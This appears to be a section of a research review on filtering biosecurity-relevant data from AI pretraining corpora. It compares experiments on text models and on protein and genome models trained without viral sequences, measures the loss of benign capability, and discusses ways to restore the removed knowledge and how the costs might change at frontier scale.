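Developers may be able to filter tokens without sorting them by subject. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, whereas a developer wants to remove the tokens that make a model more capable of something dangerous. These sets only partly overlap. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, reports an early test on biosecurity questions. Filtering out the 10% of tokens with the highest estimated influence raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Both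 numbers measure target knowledge, so they don't show how much harmless biology the influential tokens carried. For example, a token that helps a model learn how viruses enter cells could rank high on influence and also be needed for immunology.

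## Protein and genome models trained without viral sequences

Viruses are much easier to find in a database of biological sequences than in a collection of web pages. A protein language model trains on proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and a genome language model trains on the four letters of DNA. Both learn to predict letters from the letters around them. Evolution tends to eliminate changes that break a protein, so a model trained on millions of natural sequences can often predict which mutations a protein will tolerate. Biologists use such models to interpret mutations in patients' genes, predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones. The same ability could help someone find mutations that make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some have left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

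### ESM3-open and Evo 2

ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its developers removed 10.6 million training sequences that resembled either proteins found almost only in viruses or proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. They also removed 14% of the keywords that let users describe the protein they want, because those keywords were associated with viruses or toxins.

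ESM3-open's developers also trained an unfiltered version with the same amount of compute. They compared both models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, using rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the model ranked the mutations in the same order as the measurements, and 0 means that its ranking was unrelated to them. Filtering lowered the average score from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins and from 0.46 to 0.45 on others. The filtered model did no better on viral proteins than a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another, which contains no information about any particular virus. Even the unfiltered model did worse on viral proteins than EVMutation, an older statistical method that biologists fit separately to each protein and its relatives.

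Evo 2 is a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on as many as 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes so that the public model would not spread the ability to design pathogenic human viruses. They kept the viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 is competitive with leading protein models of a similar type at predicting the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins, but its predictions for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the measurements. No otherwise identical model was trained with the excluded viruses, so the exclusion may not explain all of that failure.

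The exclusion rule for Evo 2's training data covers every virus that infects a eukaryote, including adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use partly because it isn't known to cause disease. Arc Institute's announcement of the model, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, describes the excluded material more narrowly, as pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms.

Bloomfield and colleagues treat both models as early evidence that data on human pathogens is important for any model that could design more dangerous pathogens. But each model was trained with only one filter, so neither can show how the loss of capability depends on the model's size or on how much data the developer removes.

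### Five sizes and four filters

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues published in October 2026, varies both. The team used the design of ESM-2, a popular older protein model, and trained versions with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered corpus was UniRef50, a database in which one protein represents each cluster of similar ones. Four filters removed increasingly broad groups from it:

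| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The two narrowest filters remove whole viral families. If one member of a family infects people, these filters also remove its relatives that infect only animals.

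Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, so the filtered models had as much training as their unfiltered twins. The team trained the largest size only on the unfiltered corpus and the two corpora without any viruses. It then gave the models three kinds of test:

- Predicting hidden amino acids. The test hides one amino acid at a time in a protein that was not in the training data and measures the model's loss in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. A rise of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the right amino acid about 1% less probability on average.
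- Predicting the effects of mutations. The team compared the models' predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins, using the same rank correlation as ESM3-open's developers.
- Predicting contacts. When a protein folds, amino acids that are far apart along the chain can end up next to each other. The team used a small classifier to predict these pairs from the language model's internal activity, and checked the most confident predictions against known structures of 1,403 viral proteins and 1,403 non-viral ones of matching length.

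For the second test, each mutation gets a score based on the probabilities the model assigns when the mutated position is hidden:

score = log(probability of the new amino acid) − log(probability of the original one)

A very negative score means the model rates the new amino acid as unlikely at that position, which usually indicates a harmful mutation. The model was not trained on the laboratory results, so this tests what it learned from the sequences alone.

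### Almost no loss outside virology

Removing all viral sequences from the training data changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. The team also ran a statistical test that ruled out an average change of more than 0.02 nats, which is stronger evidence that performance held steady than finding no significant drop. The rank correlation for mutation prediction also changed by less than 0.009 at every size.

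Contact prediction on non-viral proteins improved slightly in models trained without viruses, by 0.73 percentage points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion. The filter may not have caused the gain. Across the four filters at 650 million parameters, the change ranged from a loss of 0.57 points to a gain of 0.73. These differences are larger than the choice of test proteins would likely explain, but they could reflect chance variation between training runs, since Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

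The broadest filter is the most interesting for benign capability because it removes about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, more than four times as many as the viral ones. It removes them because at least 30% of their sequence matches a viral protein. These proteins are like the harmless papers that a text filter discards because they share vocabulary with its targets. An average over all non-viral proteins could hide a loss on them, just as an MMLU average can hide a loss in virology.

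The team's results allow a rough estimate of that loss. The broadest filter raised a 650-million-parameter model's average loss by 0.002 nats on a sample of about 246,000 non-viral proteins, including the virus-like ones. Virus-like proteins make up about 4% of the non-viral proteins in the corpus. If the entire increase fell on them, their own loss rose by about 0.05 nats, roughly a third of the increase on viral proteins in the same test. The filter could therefore noticeably worsen the model's performance on virus-like proteins, though much less than on viral ones.

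### A loss on viral proteins that grows with size

On viral proteins, removing all viruses had almost no effect on the smallest model and a considerable one on the largest:

| Parameters | Increase in loss (nats) | Change in rank correlation for mutations | Change in contact precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material loss |
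| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

Only the two largest models had a statistically significant loss in mutation prediction. A developer who tested the filter at 35 million parameters would have concluded that it did not make the model less useful to virologists for this task. At that size, the unfiltered model had little of this ability to begin with, as in the public experiments on small text models.

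On viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's rank correlation rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much. With only 31 sets of measurements, the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one. Experiments on language models have found a similar gap between filtered and unfiltered models that widens with size.

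Longer training would probably widen the gap. The team stopped after 150,000 steps, less than a third as many as the original ESM-2 models had. At 650 million parameters, the extra loss on viral proteins from the broadest filter grew at every checkpoint, from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 at the end. The unfiltered model was still improving on viral proteins when training stopped, while the filtered one had almost stopped.

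The average drop was 0.124, but it varied widely between virus families. For retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the rank correlation fell by an average of 0.342 across six sets of measurements. These six account for just over half of the total drop, and without them the average would be about 0.07. Flaviviruses and their relatives, which include dengue and Zika, had an average drop of 0.294, but this could be chance because there were only three sets of measurements. For the influenza family, the average drop was only 0.018 across nine sets.

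Filtering seems to harm predictions most for the viruses that the unfiltered model predicts best. The unfiltered model predicted hidden amino acids far better in retroviruses than in any other virus family, and the better it predicted a family, the more filtering tended to harm those predictions. The drop for influenza may therefore be small because this model had learned little about influenza, and a better model might lose more. ESM-2 models are known to do poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models.

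### Which researchers would notice

Most biologists would lose almost nothing by using a protein model trained without viral sequences. Those who study human enzymes, crop proteins or antibiotic resistance in bacteria would hardly notice a difference from an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

HIV researchers would lose the most. They need to know which mutations the virus can tolerate, for example to predict how it might become resistant to a drug or to find parts of its surface that a vaccine could target. Gene therapists could also be affected. Many of them deliver genes with vectors made from HIV or adeno-associated virus, and a filter that removes human-infecting virus families removes both. To change the outer shell of adeno-associated virus so that it reaches the heart instead of the liver, they need to know which changes the shell can tolerate.

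On 18 of the viral datasets, the broadest filter reduced the largest model's average rank correlation by nearly half, from about 0.26 to 0.14. This loss is hard to translate into wasted laboratory work, but a laboratory that used the filtered model to choose which mutants to make would do only somewhat better than one that chose at random. The unfiltered model was a weak guide too, and many virologists would probably use a specialised method such as EVMutation instead.

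At the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness (how well the virus or its protein functions) more than predictions of stability (whether the protein keeps its shape). Viral proteins obey the same physics as other proteins, so a model can presumably learn much about stability from non-viral sequences. ESM3-open shows a similar pattern. Its accuracy on the structures of viral proteins fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its mutation predictions got much worse. A vaccine designer who wants to make a viral protein more stable might lose less from filtering than one who wants to anticipate the virus's evolution. However, the evidence on stability is thin, because only six of the viral datasets in the newer experiment measured it.

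Much of the lost capability concerns viruses that biosecurity rules don't single out. Maiwald and colleagues compared human-infecting viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens with those not on the lists. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses from the training data raised the loss by 0.070 nats on proteins from the listed viruses and by 0.361 nats on proteins from the unlisted ones. The unlisted viruses accounted for 82% of the total increase, mostly because they include retroviruses such as HIV.

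A narrower filter would keep the model useful to some virologists. At 650 million parameters, filters that removed only some virus families had little effect on the model's performance on the others, so researchers who use viruses to treat bacterial infections could keep nearly all of its ability in their field. HIV researchers would benefit much less, because even the narrowest filter removes retroviruses. Averaged over all the viral test proteins, the narrowest filter raised the loss by 0.102 nats, while the broadest, which removed 42 times as many sequences, raised it by 0.161.

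The team found these losses easy to reverse at every model size it tested. This helps virologists, but it also makes the filter a weaker safeguard.

### Why text is harder to separate

Removing viral sequences barely reduced performance outside virology, but the same may not hold for text models, because the filters for protein data make far fewer mistakes. Each entry in a protein database is labeled with its source organism, so a simple rule can find the viruses. Maiwald and colleagues report only a few corrections by hand: they added nine listed groups that the software couldn't match, removed one false match, and added three hantaviruses that cause disease in people but had no human host on record. The blocklist in the EleutherAI experiment, by contrast, probably discarded about 30 million harmless web documents.

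Sequence labels are imperfect too, because viruses sometimes leave copies of their genes in the genomes of the animals they infect, and databases label those copies as animal DNA. *Deep mining reveals the diversity of endogenous viral elements in vertebrate genomes* reports 2,040 such remnants in the genomes of 295 vertebrates, from a search that covered only some groups of viruses. A filter that relies only on labels would leave them in the training data, but one that also looks for sequences similar to viral ones would catch some of them. This problem is small compared with the difficulty of finding virology in prose.

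A database entry describes one protein, but a review of HIV treatment mixes virology with immunology and pharmacology, so a document filter keeps or discards all three together. Medical guidelines, patents and news reports also repeat many of the same facts about HIV.

Learning one subject also helps a model with related subjects more in text than in protein sequences. The protein models predicted non-viral proteins equally well with or without viruses in their training data, so viral proteins had evidently taught them little about other proteins. In the Wikipedia experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removing biology articles made a model worse at medicine and chemistry. A text filter that removed all of virology might similarly make a model worse at immunology, even if it removed nothing else.

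However, a text filter could harm virologists less than these protein filters do. Removing every viral sequence sacrifices capability across the whole field, including HIV research and gene therapy, whereas a biothreat filter for text is meant to keep most of that research in the corpus. Doing so requires more specific labels than "virus".

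## Ways to reduce or restore the lost knowledge

Without labels that precise, filters will remove some legitimate biology. A developer can make up for part of the loss by adding other biology text, letting the model look things up, or giving approved users a version that has the missing knowledge. Small experiments support all three. But any method that restores knowledge for virologists can also help attackers, unless the developer controls who gets access.

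### Replacing the removed text

In the 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues made up for removed documents by drawing on a larger initial pool, and O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap in the weak filter's annealing data with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. Those flagged documents share vocabulary with the targets, so they probably protect adjacent knowledge well. A model could lose more knowledge than either team measured if its developer fills the gap with ordinary web pages or doesn't fill it at all.

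Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the project, later wrote in an online discussion that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology offsets most of the loss of benign knowledge. He was speaking for himself and gave no figures. The paper's results can't confirm his claim, because the weakly filtered model's higher MMLU score could come from either the added biology or the milder filtering of its annealing data. A developer could separate the two effects by running the annealing stage twice with the same filter, replacing flagged documents with general web pages in one run and with biology that passed the filter in the other. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

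In the Wikipedia experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, articles on other subjects replaced the removed ones, but the weakly filtered model still became worse at medicine and chemistry. The paper measures this as a compute penalty. The weak filter's penalty was 7% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, meaning that an unfiltered model would need 7% less compute to reach the same loss. On culture, geography and history, the penalty was −10%, which is a gain.

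Developers can also run out of suitable biology text and have to repeat some of it. The EleutherAI experiment barely tested the effect of this repetition. If the removed documents were of average length, filtering out 8.42% of all documents meant that the model saw each remaining one about 1.09 times on average. A developer who has already used every available immunology paper might have to repeat those left after filtering far more often.

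Repeating the papers that survive the filter helps only with facts that those papers contain. If ten papers mention a fact and four or five survive, showing the model each of them twice brings the number of encounters back to about nine, although repeated wording probably teaches less than new wording. A fact reported in only one paper is lost if the filter removes that paper. Repetition therefore protects common knowledge better than the rare facts that specialists need.

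### Letting the model look things up

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use information in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the target papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

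This is encouraging for a virologist whose model can search the literature. If she asks how stable a vaccine strain is at room temperature, the model can read the answer in a paper it never saw in training. But the test measures little beyond reading comprehension, because each answer is in one short passage that someone has already picked out. It doesn't show that a filtered model could find the passage, combine it with others, or notice that a later paper contradicts it.

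Some knowledge is useful only if the model has it before anyone asks. If a doctor describes a patient with a fever and an odd blood count, a model that has never learned about a rare virus has little reason to search for it. Expert judgement is also hard to look up. When a virologist suspects that a result is an artefact, she is drawing on many similar experiments, most of which she couldn't name.

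Search reduces the benign loss but also weakens the safety gain, because a filtered model can read an abstract just as well for an attacker as for a benign user. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could find the information without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for single facts, but it is less convincing for a model that can read hundreds of papers and turn them into a plan.

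A developer can partly close this gap with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of target material. In the experiment, models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But a legitimate virologist would then lose the benefit of search too. All of the safeguards failed when the team combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

A company that keeps its weights private has a better option. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of dual-use papers only for trusted users. The public would still get a model without that knowledge, as long as the company also restricted what the model could find on the open web.

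### A second model for approved users

Kyle O'Brien has also proposed training two models from one filtered base. The developer would pretrain once on filtered data and make a copy after annealing. One copy would get the usual chat training and serve more than 99% of users. The other would continue pretraining on the withheld documents before its chat training, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it. The developer would then not need a second full pretraining run to make a model for registered users.

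Roland and colleagues tested a similar approach on models with 800 million parameters. They pretrained a base model on web pages, code and general scientific papers, then trained a separate copy, or branch, on each of four withheld subjects. One subject was virology, with about 40 million tokens of research papers. They mixed in four batches of general text for every specialist batch to preserve the effects of the base model's earlier training. On average, the branches predicted text in their own subjects about as well as models that had seen the same material throughout pretraining.

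That result is better than one might expect, because *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that models learn less about a subject when its data is added after pretraining. But each withheld subject made up only 0.25% of the training text, and Roland and colleagues warn that the methods' results may diverge with more specialist data or repeated passes through it. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, so nobody knows whether the virology branch would help a virologist as much as a model that had learned virology from the start.

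In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, which almost entirely restored performance on viral proteins. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the most expensive case took 12 to 20 processor-hours, or $47 to $79. That is less than half a percent of the pretraining compute, by the usual estimate. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at other proteins. At 650 million parameters, it raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats and closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral ones.

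Those prices make a branch inexpensive for a developer, but also for an attacker. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and has the missing text can try to make the same branch without registering. Text models may need more training before they recover the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 305 million tokens of target papers and still found substantial resistance. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50.

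If a company keeps its weights private and offers a separate branch of its model that has the withheld knowledge, computation is unlikely to be the main expense. The company has to give the branch its own chat training and safety tests, check who its users are, and keep a second model running for a small number of people. There is also a security risk, because a thief who stole the branch's weights would get the knowledge that the filter was meant to withhold.

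Roland and colleagues tested low-rank adapters (LoRA) as a way to reduce that last drawback. These small sets of extra weights work on top of a base model whose own weights stay fixed, so one base can serve everyone. With one adapter switched on, the results were close to those of data filtering. With all four on, performance fell in every subject. This could inconvenience, for example, a gene-therapy company that needs both virology and specialised code.

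### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

A developer might also get models with and without the hazardous knowledge from a single pretraining run. Normally, each batch of text can change every weight in the model. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes a way to limit which weights a given document can change. The developer reserves some weights for the hazardous knowledge and directs the updates from documents containing it to those weights. Setting them to zero after training should remove the knowledge and leave the rest of the model mostly intact.

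Gradient routing could reduce benign losses through an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights have specialised in the target subject, they also pick up much of what the model learns about it from unlabelled documents. The developer could therefore label only the clearest targets and leave doubtful papers in the corpus, where their ordinary immunology would still train the rest of the model. *Gradient Routing* argues that a developer who filters the data, by contrast, may have to choose between leaving in enough general biology to build a weapon and making the model useless at biology. The paper says only that routing could avoid this choice "in principle", and that the results depend heavily on the training settings.

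In the Wikipedia experiment, the original method was very inefficient. By the end of training, its model was only about where the weakly filtered one had been after 20% of the run. *Beyond Data Filtering* introduces a variant called selective gradient masking, which disrupts the rest of the model less. It reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. The table gives compute penalties after deletion of those weights:

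| Method | Biology (target) | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The paper's claim that masking gives a better trade-off than filtering is correct by its own measure. At any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects, the masked model was worse at biology, which was the aim. But developers release finished models, and the finished masked model lost much more medicine and chemistry knowledge than the weakly filtered one. It was also weaker at biology. An unfiltered model would need 1% of the full compute to match its biology performance, compared with 5% to match the weakly filtered model's. Whether that reduction justifies a 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects depends on how dangerous the remaining knowledge is.

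Masking has a clearer advantage over filtering when labels are missing. In another experiment, the team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the masked model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The share of unlabelled Spanish that the model effectively learned from shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, these are tiny models, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous virology is from the rest of virology.

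Approved users could keep the version with the reserved weights still in place. Under the settings in the table, that version would serve them poorly in biology, where its penalty was 85% even before deletion. Looser settings reduced this to 30%, with almost no loss in other subjects. But deleting those weights from the looser version raised its biology penalty only to 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering, so the settings that improved the approved version also left more target knowledge in the public one.

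### Removable modules in larger models

Roland and colleagues use a similar method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject instead of reserving existing weights. Virology papers always train the virology module, and in the main experiment they also train the shared weights about half the time. During some general batches, the team switches on a random module so that the model works with or without it. Deleting the virology module before release should give roughly the model that filtering would have produced.

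At 800 million parameters, GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering on general text, the subjects it kept and the subjects it removed. One GRAM training run produced all five versions of the model, while filtering needed a separate run for each. Switching on several modules at once did not hurt performance, unlike switching on several adapters.

The team's compute ratio shows the small differences more clearly. A ratio of 0.96 means a model predicts text as well as the unfiltered one did after 96% of its training. In a test on 400-million-parameter models, the team hid half of the labels. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering scored 0.99, so GRAM did slightly more damage to benign capability. On the removed subjects, where lower is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. A filter with every label scored only 0.92 on general text, probably because the other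 models had learned something about general text from the specialist papers.

Roland and colleagues trained a series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters to see whether these results hold at larger sizes. Every restricted model retained knowledge of virology but not of cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The gap that widened with size was therefore in those three subjects, and the series did not test removing virology. Filtering, adapters and GRAM all kept performance on general text and virology fairly close to the unfiltered level, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at nearly every size.

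The exception was GRAM's unusually high virology score at 5 billion parameters. For that model, the team had changed how it combined updates without reducing the extra weight it gave to specialist text, and it expects a corrected run to score close to the filtered model. The team trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so small differences at those sizes mean little.

A developer could delete the modules from an open-weight release and switch them on for approved users of a private version. But Roland and colleagues don't know whether chat training would preserve the separation, and they warn that a clean split may be impossible when the knowledge to remove overlaps heavily with the knowledge to keep. Neither team tried to separate knowledge of how to enhance viruses from knowledge of immunology.

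## Whether the cost stays small at frontier scale

Even the largest of these experiments used far less computing power than it takes to train the models that scientists now use. Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model in the EleutherAI experiment took about 3.1 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power behind AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 16,000 times as many.

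*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a newer but more speculative estimate. It puts the training compute of a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, about 41,000 times that of the EleutherAI model.

### How far the experiments reach

The studies that varied model size stopped even earlier. The figures for the first two rows use the common rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the first also assumes 20 tokens of text per parameter:

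| Experiment | Largest model | Operations | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 million times as many |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 170,000 times as many |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 times as many |

A 16,000-fold increase in computation is about 14 doublings. If a developer split the increase evenly between a larger model and more text, both would grow about 126-fold, to roughly 870 billion parameters and 70 trillion tokens.

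Grok 4 is one of a growing number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI dates the first to February 2025 and projects around 30 by the start of 2027. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap between these models and filtering experiments widens unless the compute used in the experiments grows as quickly.

Developers have filtered pretraining data for larger models but haven't published a comparison. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 134 times as many processor-hours as training one EleutherAI model, an increase of roughly seven of the 14 doublings. Anthropic reportedly filtered some weapons-related text for Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that training that model took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but labels the estimate speculative.

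### A fixed filter and a required filter

Whether the cost stays small depends on what the developer holds constant as models grow.

Suppose the developer keeps the same filter, so that it goes on removing the same kinds of documents. The cost at a given model size is then:

fixed-filter cost = adjacent score of the unfiltered model − adjacent score of the model trained with that filter

Alternatively, the developer may want every model, however large, to stay below some chosen level of target knowledge. A larger model may need a broader filter to stay there:

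required-filter cost = adjacent score of the unfiltered model − adjacent score of the model trained with the narrowest filter that keeps it below that level

As models get larger, the loss of benign capability from using a given filter and the loss from keeping target knowledge below a set level can move in opposite directions. The public scaling experiments measure the effects of a given filter or of perfectly sorted data. None of them measures how much more text must be removed from a larger model's training data to keep its target knowledge below a set level.

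This distinction also explains how filtering can become "more effective with scale" while filtered models become more dangerous. Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text falls as a power of training compute for both filtered and unfiltered models, but with a smaller exponent for the filtered ones. Write C for compute, α for the unfiltered exponent and β for the smaller, filtered one:

- unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)
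- filtered loss = b × C^(−β)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute at which an unfiltered model matches a filtered model trained with compute C. This matching compute grows as C^(β/α), and the compute slowdown grows as C^(1 − β/α). Both exponents are positive, so as C grows, the filtered model keeps improving on the filtered subject but falls further behind an unfiltered model trained with the same compute.

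In a hypothetical case where β is half of α, a filtered model trained with 10,000 units of compute might match an unfiltered one trained with 100. With 100 million units, it would match an unfiltered one trained with 10,000. The slowdown grows from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000, but the filtered model still gains knowledge, since the unfiltered model it matches now has 100 times as much training compute.

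Rathi and Radford's slowdowns give a rough estimate for a model trained with Grok 4's compute, 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With their document filter, which has a slowdown of about 30, the model would predict target text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are in about that range. With token removal, which has a slowdown of about 7,000, the model would match an unfiltered one trained with 7 × 10²² operations, only about twice the compute of an EleutherAI model.

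If the trend continued, both slowdowns would be larger by then. Loss on medical papers is also a weak proxy for a model's ability to help with a weapon. But a developer who needs a very capable model to have no more biological threat knowledge than EleutherAI's unfiltered model would need a slowdown of about 16,000-fold, far more than document filtering has publicly achieved.

### Larger models get more from expert text

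A larger model may lose more when a filter removes specialised papers, because it would have learned more from them. To explain why the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size, Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from other text. As models grow, they suggest, more of the improvement comes from facts and reasoning specific to the subject, which a filtered model can't get elsewhere.

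They speculate about this for the subjects they removed on purpose, but the same logic applies to papers that a filter removes by mistake. A small model learns little from a study of immune cells in hepatitis B patients, whereas a very large one might learn the result, the method and its weaknesses.

On the other hand, a biothreat filter usually leaves much of the adjacent literature in place, and the large model can learn more from that too. The net loss of benign capability could therefore be larger or smaller at frontier scale.

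*DETER* provides one of the few tests of how the damage changes with scale, in its results on medicine and biology. With document filtering, the damage to biology didn't clearly grow as models went from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. With token filtering, it was greatest in the largest model, but that model also had a larger share of its tokens filtered. With both filters, the damage to biology stayed at roughly a quarter to a third of the damage to medicine.

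If that ratio held at much larger model sizes, adjacent losses would grow whenever target losses did. Four sizes with one run each are too few to establish that it would hold.

### Larger models learn from fewer documents

Larger models also seem to need to see a fact fewer times to learn it, as Chang and colleagues found, so a fixed filter should reduce their benign capability less. But learning from fewer examples also helps them pick up the dangerous facts that the filter misses.

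Suppose 30 papers in a corpus mention a harmless fact about a livestock virus and 400 mention a dangerous one. A filter removes 60% of the first group and 98% of the second, leaving 12 papers with the harmless fact and 8 with the dangerous one.

- A small model that needs 15 encounters learns neither fact. The filter works, at the price of some veterinary knowledge.
- A larger model that needs 6 encounters learns both. The benign loss has disappeared, and so has the protection.
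- To keep the larger model from learning the dangerous fact, the developer has to leave at most 5 of the 400 papers. If the lower threshold that achieves this also removes 85% of the harmless papers, only 4 or 5 of those remain, and the larger model loses the harmless fact as well.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why good benign scores from a large filtered model could be a bad sign. A developer would have to check the target score before treating the benign scores as a success.

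Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might show "U-shaped" scaling, meaning that it gets more effective up to some model size and then less so, once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. They recall that GPT-2 could produce basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents, some of which contained short passages of French.

Roland and colleagues' results show no sign of such a reversal up to 5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each filtered model on a fixed sample of about half a million tokens from each subject it had missed. Small models recovered much of the lost performance, but the larger the model, the less the sample helped it catch up with the unfiltered model.

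The test's design accounts for part of this, because the sample equalled about 22% of each subject's training text for the smallest model and only 0.2% for the largest. A filter that misses a constant share of a growing corpus would let more text through to a larger model, so the test doesn't quite reproduce a leaky filter.

Results on relearning also conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text, as a proportion of pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered models of the same size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports the opposite for one of its tests on viral proteins. The larger protein models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they started so much further behind that they needed more sequences in total. The results may differ because the protein models all had the same amount of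 pretraining, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

The cost also depends on the quality of the filter. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they trained, and they point out that this advantage shrinks as the trained model grows. A company building the most capable model has no better model to label its data.

This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because recognising a paper about enhancing viruses is much easier than learning to enhance them. Rathi and Radford also found that a token classifier could outperform the weaker classifier that produced its training labels, but a document classifier could not. Developers who filter whole documents may therefore depend more on good labels from the start.

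### Working out what the filter removed

Even a filter that removed all the biological threat data might not keep dangerous knowledge out of a very capable model. Some critics of filtering argue that people discovered the dangerous facts once, so a model with enough knowledge of general biology could work them out again. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove some of the general biology too, and the loss of benign capability could become very large.

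The protein models offer a limited test of this. Maiwald and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen no viral sequences and fine-tuned it only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a second set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

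Text or data that a filter allows can therefore restore part of the capability that filtering removed. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The broader pattern in these experiments also favours filtering, because the models depended on data from a virus family to predict that family's sequences well and didn't readily generalise from other families.

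Much expert biology is probably hard to deduce for the same reason. A model can't work out from textbooks how long a particular virus survives on steel, because somebody has to measure it. Laboratory methods may be easier to deduce, since a model that knows how to grow one virus could adapt the procedure to another. Removing its knowledge of the general method would make it less useful to vaccine researchers.

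Broadening a filter to stop such inferences can substantially reduce benign capability. In the Wikipedia experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the strict filter suppressed biology barely more than the weak one, but it raised the compute penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment from 7% to 67%.

These were small models, and nobody proposes removing all of chemistry to prevent biological attacks. Still, this is one of the few public measurements of how much benign capability a model loses when the filter is broader.

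### Replacement text and tools

The 2025 experiments replaced the filtered documents with other text, which may have limited the losses. Such text could run short at frontier scale, because a company that trains on tens of trillions of tokens has probably already used most of the good immunology papers several times.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites work that found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same data. Suppose a developer already trains its model on every immunology paper four times, and a filter removes half of them. The developer would need eight passes through the rest to keep the amount of immunology training constant, and the later passes would teach the model less than new papers would.

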